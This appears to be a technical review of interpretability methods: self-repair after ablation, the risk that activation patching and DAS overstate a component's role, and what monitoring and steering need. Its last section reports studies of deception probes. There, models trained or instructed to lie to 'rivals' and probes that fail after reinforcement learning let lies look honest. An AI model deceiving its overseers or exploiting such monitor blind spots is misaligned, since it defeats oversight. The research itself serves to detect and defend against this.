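*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of an entire attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution in response, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where they made up for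 about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

The relative importance of the two responses depended on the layer's depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from reduced suppression by the MLPs, and the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. In the early layers, the direct effect was close to zero but the total effect was large, because those layers work through later ones, so measuring a layer's direct effect cannot replace ablating it.

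Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backup components because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because their model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout. But dropout could still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2.

### Partial and noisy repair

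Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of training text, and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that favoured the right token made the model more confident in that token.

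Some of the repair involved no response from any later head or MLP. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens it, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains is amplified. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

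$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 to the logit, and removing the head's contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. The size of the effect depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

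Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that had been counteracting the head and did so less after it was ablated. In Llama-7B, for example, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. They concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

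They were less worried about what this means for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that understates every component's effect will usually still pick out the most important ones. This reasoning is reasonable when the model compensates only partly for a lost component, but it doesn't apply to components whose loss the model makes up for completely.

### Every ablation as a dose

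*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation: later components always respond in proportion to an earlier component's output, rather than switching on when that component is ablated. On this account, ablation reveals the response by changing the output.

To test this, they had to vary the size of the disturbance, not just delete a component. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact, so one was true and the other false. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that carried much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with their values on the partner statement cut the gap between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

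If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then gives a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

Suppose that the activation is 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner. Then $m = 1$, and for the true statement $\Delta = -6$. Zero ablation gives a dose of $2(1-0)/(-6) = -1/3$, which is already past neutral and slightly favours the wrong answer. These are the doses for several replacement values:

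| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 (mean ablation, if the average is 2) | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 (the midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| −2 | −1 | +1 |

The same zero ablation therefore overshoots on one statement and leaves a third of the signal on the other. It can overshoot much further when the two activations are close together. With activations of 1.5 and 0.5, the midpoint is still 1, but zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the first statement.

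Mean ablation has the same problem. It was neutral on average in Ahmad and colleagues' data, but the dose for individual statements reached 5.1 in size, far outside the neuron's natural range. Resample ablation with statements from the same task is about equally likely to change little, when the replacement statement has the same answer, or to give nearly a full swap, when it has the opposite answer.

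### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of each model responded to the dose. They chose neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. With the core at dose $\lambda$, they replaced one direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had given the core a matching dose. The resulting drop in the model's preference for the right answer is that direction's contribution, $E$. A negative value means that the direction was working against the right answer. Between doses of −1 and +1, they found that

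$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. They call a direction with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay.

One counterweight in the last layer of Mistral-7B contributes about −0.39 on its own and has a $\gamma$ of about −0.40. According to the formula, it contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core is neutral and roughly zero after a full swap. An ablation that neutralised the core would therefore raise the neuron's contribution by 0.40. The neuron would still work against the right answer, only less strongly, although the change looks like compensation. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as ablation releasing a standing opposition.

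A backup component C can look idle even if it always follows the same formula, such as adding 2 minus two thirds of whatever A adds. C then adds nothing when A adds 3, and 2 when A is removed. Removing A completely can't distinguish this from a switch that turns on when A fails, but halving A's contribution can. C would add 1 if it followed the formula, and either nothing or 2 if it were a switch.

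By Ahmad and colleagues' criterion, 68 of the 81 directions that the core could affect followed the law. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The team fitted each line using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the direction's full range of response, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model.

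They also found signs of these connections in the weights. The more closely the core's output aligned with a direction's input weights, the larger $\gamma$ tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, this alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicted the size of a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted $\gamma$.

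### How far the law reaches

An ablation doesn't change the weights of later components, so in one sense any response to it was already built in. The substantive claim is that the response is proportional to the dose. The evidence is good but not as strong as "68 of 81 directions passed" suggests, because a direction passed if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if its response wasn't linear. One strong counterweight in Mistral passed, although its fitted line predicted the responses at new doses no better than a constant would have.

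Straight segments joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new doses better than the fitted lines did, and a curve did better still. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows only that the response is smooth and approximately linear. They claim the law only for activations within the natural range, because most directions respond less than the line predicts beyond a full swap, and ablations often push activations outside that range.

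The main experiment covers one true/false task, and the researchers selected directions with a recognisable connection to truth, so they don't expect the ratio of counterweights to relays to hold elsewhere. As a broader test, they varied two of the name movers in GPT-2 small on the name task. The circuit has ten later heads, seven of which are backup heads. Seven of the ten followed the law, including five backup heads, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was the negative head that McDougall and colleagues had studied, with a $\gamma$ of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next.

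Two of the other three heads showed no measurable response. The third, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the first negative head, through which it receives much of the signal. The number of heads that pass depends on the choice of reference activations. All ten passed under the convention used for the true/false task.

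The law might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because each random replacement gives a different dose. Nobody has shown this for ordinary text, where a prompt has no natural counterpart to define the dose. Ahmad and colleagues also don't rule out that some components are unconnected to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

### Several routes to the same repair

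The claim that there are several mechanisms still has some support. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the examples they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because swapping an activation for its partner's value doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas deleting a head usually does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters for deletions.

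In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the right name in the name task. They measured how much of the repair came from reduced suppression by negative heads, from changes in all other heads and MLPs, and from rescaling. When they removed the top ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the repair totaled 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs.

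They then compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. A negative number in the last column means the model's preference for the right name grew.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Restored by reduced suppression | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLPs | Restored by rescaling | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
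| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In the three smallest models, the repair after ablation was large enough that the output alone would suggest the ablated heads were useless or slightly harmful. The repair came mainly from reduced suppression in the smallest model and from other heads in the next two. The exact split depends on which heads count as suppressors. Gupta and colleagues used the two highest-scoring heads in each model, so any weaker suppressors would appear under "other heads".

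A further experiment suggests that the suppressor heads and backup heads respond to different things. Gupta and colleagues left the retrieval heads intact but removed their output from the input of selected later heads. The suppressor heads suppressed less, as they had after a full ablation, but the backup heads barely responded. The backup heads must therefore respond to some wider change in the model, not just to the missing output of the retrieval heads.

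Repair was much weaker in the three largest models, but their individual heads still responded. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the other heads together restored only 0.07 logits. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 of them at their normal output, however, the ablation lowered the model's preference for the right name by a further 0.30 logits. They suggest that responses in opposite directions may partly cancel, though they haven't tested this.

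These results are compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' law, because suppressors and backups could both respond in proportion to the disturbance. The law would then predict how much each head compensates, but not what it responds to or how it changes the output. Of two heads with the same negative $\gamma$, one could compensate by subtracting less from the right answer and the other by copying it more.

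## How patching can overstate a component's role

Copying a whole activation from one run into another transfers many kinds of information at once. Researchers looking for a single variable, such as which of two names came first, therefore often copy only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. They usually train that direction to produce the effect they are looking for. Like optimized edits at random heads, patching along a trained direction can produce a large effect at a place the model barely uses.

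### Patching along a learned direction

Let $h_b$ be the activation in the base run, which the experimenter wants to change, and $h_s$ the activation in the source run, which supplies the new value. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching along it gives

$$h' = h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v$$

The patched activation matches the source activation $h_s$ along $v$ and the base activation $h_b$ in every direction orthogonal to $v$. For example, if $h_b = (1, 2)$, $h_s = (5, 7)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the patched activation is $(5, 2)$.

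Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the direction $v$ by gradient descent. The researcher first writes down a small algorithm that the model might be following. For the name task, it could be "note whether the repeated name came first or second, then give the other name", where the variable is the repeated name's position. The algorithm predicts the answer to the base prompt when the variable takes its value from the source prompt. DAS then adjusts $v$ to make the patched model give that answer. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that only the alignment between model and algorithm has trainable parameters, so the model itself doesn't change. DAS can also learn several directions at once by rotating the activation space and swapping a chosen number of the new coordinates.

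The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs on which the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesized algorithm predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how models choose pronouns, takes a high score to mean that the model faithfully implements that algorithm.

DAS is useful because models often spread a variable over many neurons, and patching neurons one at a time would miss it. However, its training objective depends only on the model's output, so DAS can select a direction that produces the right output even if the model doesn't normally use it.

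### A direction made of two useless parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can overstate a component's role. A patch along a direction $v$ can change the answer only if the two runs differ along $v$ and the later layers respond to changes along $v$. The difference between the runs can come from one part of $v$, while the later layers respond to another part.

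Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the weights out of them are $(0, 2, 1)$, so

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but feeds nothing. The unit $h_2$ feeds the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Suppose that the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

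| What the experimenter copies | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, entirely because of $h_1$. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives the patch, which adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The change to $h_1$ has no effect on the output, but the change to $h_2$ adds 4 to it and gives $h_2$ a value that it never takes on any input. The patch therefore uses a difference in $h_1$ to change $h_2$, although the two units are not connected in the network. It changes the output as much as patching $h_3$ does, even though copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full has no effect.

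### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the name task. In the known circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names into the residual stream, and the name mover heads in later layers use it to attend to the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and the researchers who mapped the circuit had found that it contributed little.

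Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction for name order in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each patch lowered the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A drop of 100% makes the two logits equal, and a larger drop makes the wrong name's logit higher. They then repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation. For the MLP, this is the part that its output matrix cancels, and for the residual stream, they used the part that the name movers don't read.

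| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching just one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of this effect depended on the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, even though patching that part alone did nothing. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions can't affect anything downstream.

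Overfitting doesn't explain the result, since Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned. They expect such directions to exist in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The signal between those components is part of the MLP's input, so some of the MLP's hidden activations will vary with the signal, and the output matrix can write in nearly any direction.

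The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Removing the part that the name movers ignore made little difference. The direction was also similar to one that Makelov and colleagues had calculated separately from the gradient of the name movers' attention (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). They recommend using DAS in the residual stream, which every update at a token position must pass through, and checking the result by something other than its effect on the output.

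Makelov and colleagues also suggest how ROME can rewrite a fact at layers where tracing doesn't locate it, as Hase and colleagues found. The matrix that ROME adds to the MLP's output matrix can produce output from activations that had no effect through the original matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits with an intervention on one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that had no effect through the original matrix, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit could therefore work by detecting the subject from information that the layer had never passed on, whether or not the layer stored the fact. This makes the override explanation more concrete, although the test used only an approximation of ROME.

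### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called these directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, from the group that developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the directions are facts about the network's geometry and that a good method should be able to find them.

The small network shows why this is a reasonable position. Changing its input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. One can divide this change among $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, or among another set of three perpendicular directions. In the second set, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes +4, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes −4, and $h_3$ contributes +4. Described this way, the network computes $x - x + x$, and the patch reveals one of two contributions that normally cancel. Both descriptions fit the network's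 behaviour equally well.

Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but doubt that it describes GPT-2. One MLP after another would need to have strong contributions that cancel almost exactly, and the experiment with random weights suggests that such directions exist regardless of what an MLP has learned. They acknowledge that this argument is about plausibility and that they can't rule out cancellation in any particular MLP.

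Wu and colleagues also object to the test of removing the ignored part of a direction. In the small network, they calculate that this test would leave only 20% of the effect of patching $h_3$, the unit that produces all of the network's output. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the 20% figure depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. With rescaling, the whole effect survives. It also survives for $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because removing the ignored part turns both directions into multiples of $(0, 2, 1)$. The test can't distinguish them in a network with one output, so the objection holds for this example even though the 20% figure doesn't. The objection is weaker for an MLP with 768 outputs, where different directions can have different effects.

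Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the direction in the MLP switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a percentage drop can look large when almost nothing has changed. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, lowering it to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 in this experiment, so a drop of 46.7% was substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components carry the signal and that three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

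Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so there is no reason to expect it to work for any other fact.

The two sides agree on most of what matters for localization. Both expect directions that rely on ignored dimensions to be common in MLPs, and both think DAS can find variables that a model uses. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the learned direction switched 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. So neither side would say that GPT-2 tracks name order in this MLP. They disagree about what to call an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example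 of such an effect as evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a way to measure how much of a learned effect the network itself produces. They compare the learned effect with the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, which involves no training.

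Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score with respect to the state. For a small change, copying the whole state moves the score by about $w^\top\Delta$. If one splits the state into two parts at right angles to each other, then $\Delta = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$ and

$$w^\top\Delta = w^\top\Delta_1 + w^\top\Delta_2$$

The effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state moves the score by 10 and copying a learned part moves it by 25, copying the rest must move it by about −15. Under this approximation, a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest moves the score in the opposite direction. This gives no reason to think that the part has a larger effect because it isolates the variable from interference.

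A two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz shows where the extra effect can come from. Suppose the two runs differ only in the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output responds equally to both coordinates, so $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state moves the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ moves it by 1.207, because this also shifts the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. Patching along the perpendicular direction shifts the second coordinate the opposite way and moves the output by −0.207.

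Now suppose the output responds only to the second coordinate, so $w = (0, 1)$. Copying the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching along the halfway direction still moves it by 0.5. The same thing happens in Makelov and colleagues' small network, where one coordinate varies and a different one affects the output.

The largest effect of any single direction depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$:

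$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 60°, patching the best direction has 1.5 times the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the ratio can reach about 3.3.

### The training objective sets the size of the effect

Researchers commonly train DAS with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the source prompt's answer, so it rewards directions that move the output further than the source prompt itself would. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error whose target is the total effect of the input, the change in output from replacing the entire prompt. They started both versions from the same initial directions.

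They first did this at the last state before the output, in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so copying all of it gives exactly the total effect. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. With the squared error, it was typically within about 3% of the total effect. On a film-review sentiment task, DAS with cross-entropy produced 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect in the six smallest models (124 million to 1 billion parameters).

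Only the loss differed, so the excess comes mostly from the loss. The output does move that far, so the excess is not just a measurement artifact, but the number measures what a trained patch can make the model do.

Most localization studies patch states inside the network, where a single site carries only some of the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 sites in the six small models, each site being one region of a sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these sites. For example, in Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while patching the learned direction produced 86%.

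At 4,300 sites, the learned direction moved the answer although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when it also copied a second region of the same layer. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total effect and nine in ten below 43%. Still, counting every significant effect as a location would place the concept at thousands of sites from which the network passes on almost nothing.

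Many of these effects depend on attention. A learned patch can make later heads attend more to the patched position and so pick up information they would otherwise not have used. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base-run values. The effect at "cherished" fell from 86% to 9%, the same effect as whole-state patching had there. Across all sites, fixing the weights removed 58% of the excess.

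Training DAS to reproduce the total effect doesn't solve the problem inside the network, because a single site doesn't normally produce all of that effect. DAS trained this way still typically had a larger effect than whole-state patching. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching at each site, it came close. This confirms that the size of a learned effect follows the training target, so the match doesn't show whether DAS found the right direction.

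On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks localization methods by how far their patches move the output, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps for six models and found that the entire gap came from DAS having a larger effect at its best sites, not from its finding sites that the network uses more.

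Whole-state patching is a good reference for the size of a direction's effect, but it can't show whether the direction represents the variable. Patching the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), and the direction passed Makelov and colleagues' other checks. In their small network, patching the misleading direction changes the output exactly as much as patching the whole state, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. Whole-state patching also measures a net effect, which can be small because contributions within the state cancel or because of self-repair.

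### Alignments that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS belongs to a framework called causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. An alignment map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and so determines which changes correspond. DAS normally restricts this map to a rotation, which assumes that the network represents each variable along straight directions. The framework doesn't require this, and there is evidence that networks represent some variables in more complicated ways.

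Removing the restriction makes the framework almost uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task describes every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and has, for every possible output, some state that produces it. Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the base and source inputs from their activations, look up the answer the algorithm would give, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

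Sutter and colleagues also used a reversible neural network to learn such maps for an algorithm that solves the name task by tracking the order of the names. The maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely but was sometimes higher.

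In practice, a map still has to be learnable. On a simpler task, none of the maps tested could align a small network with an algorithm that stores a copy of the first input, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. The maps for the name task also failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so success on new names is better evidence than a high score on familiar ones.

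High interchange accuracy is therefore evidence about a network only under an assumption about how the network represents information. Probes have the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task that the model doesn't perform. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is represented linearly.

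The problem remains even with linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. Patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number can make the subject's gender determine whether the model writes "is" or "are". The result would suggest that the model normally uses gender to choose the verb, though it doesn't.

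They report that DAS also finds such features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it uses linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Unlike the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' network, the direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, so looking for normally inactive units that the patch activates wouldn't expose the mistake. Copying the whole final state would expose it, because the state from "The woman next to the counter" still leads to "is".

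## What monitoring, steering, editing and assurance each need to know

A company might monitor a model for deceptive replies, steer it to be more polite, edit it to correct a fact, or argue that it is safe to release. Each use depends on a different claim about the model, so each needs different evidence. Some of these uses don't require knowing how the model normally works.

| Use | What has to be true | Evidence for it | What can stay unknown |
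|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The readout tracks the problem in deployment and after further training | Error rates on labelled cases from new contexts and later versions of the model | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |
| Steering | The change produces the behaviour at an acceptable cost | Comparisons with random directions and with prompting, on new inputs | Whether the behaviour normally arises this way |
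| Editing and removal | The change lasts | Reworded questions, further training and attempts to recover the old answer | Where the model first stored the information |
| Assurance | The behaviour doesn't occur while the representation is inactive | Evidence that the readout misses little and that no other route exists | Very little |

### Probes as monitors

A monitor can rely on information that the model does not use, as long as that information stays correlated with the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites two very different results on whether deception probes meet this condition. In one, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so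 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

In 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues evaluated deception probes on four models after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Outside the probes' training domain, the average AUROC was 0.376, even though the reinforcement learning never rewarded the models for evading the probes. The standard deviation was 0.261, so some probes may still have worked well.

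Jayabahu shows that an AUROC below 0.5, which might suggest that a model has learned to hide the truth, can also result from how the researcher trained the probe. In his experiment, the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes every time, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

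Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In all of them, the true bit and the answer that the model is supposed to give are the same, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe tracks. With rivals, the two are always opposites, and therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A probe that looks terrible at detecting the truth is then an excellent detector of the expected answer. Jayabahu compared probes trained on allies alone with probes trained on both kinds of conversation. These are the AUROCs for truth at the last layer, in conversations with rivals:

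| Model | Rivals told a falsehood | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to deceive with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to deceive with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards but gave all rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

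The truth was still decodable in every case. The probes trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers. But extra conversations with allies would not have removed the ambiguity in the labels.

This kind of failure would be serious for a monitor that compares the model's answers with the probe's readings. If Gemma told a rival 0 when the truth was 1, the probe trained on allies would also lean towards 0, so the lie would look honest. Testing the probe on more allies wouldn't expose the problem. For one wording of the system prompt, two of Jayabahu's probes were perfect on allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals.

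The first of those probes was retrained on that wording, and the second was trained on a separate reference wording. Across 14 wordings, retrained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Someone who retrained the probe each time could mistake changes in the probe for changes in the model. A fixed probe can also fail when the task changes. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe from the original task fell to 0.282 in one version of Gemma, although newly trained probes reached 1.000.

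Probes trained on contrasting instructions, like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, have a related problem. Their labels record whether the instruction was deceptive, not whether the model lied. If the model lies at a rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and each instruction is equally common, the two labels agree on a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

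of cases. With lying rates of 10% and 70%, for example, one label in five would be wrong. Jayabahu also found that such probes could still tell the instructions apart when the replies contained no claim at all, true or false. A high score may therefore mean that a probe detects the instruction.

Jayabahu's own remedy requires labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have. The successful probes may also be detecting a copy of the input, because the system prompt states the bit in the main experiments. When Gemma had to infer the bit, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than guessing up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in that version of the experiment.

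A monitor doesn't have to read something the model uses. In the Gemma model trained with rewards, steering along the direction of the perfect probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Causal evidence could still help predict whether a monitor will keep working after further training, which is more likely to preserve a representation the model needs for its task than one that could drift without affecting performance. This is only a plausible argument, and it doesn't replace remeasuring the monitor's errors after each round of training.

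### Steering for a result

Someone who steers a model only to change its behaviour can judge the method by its results. For instance, Dutta and colleagues' steering raises maths scores, whether it improves the model's reasoning or just makes the model write out its working. Controls still matter, because a random direction or a simple instruction might work just as well.

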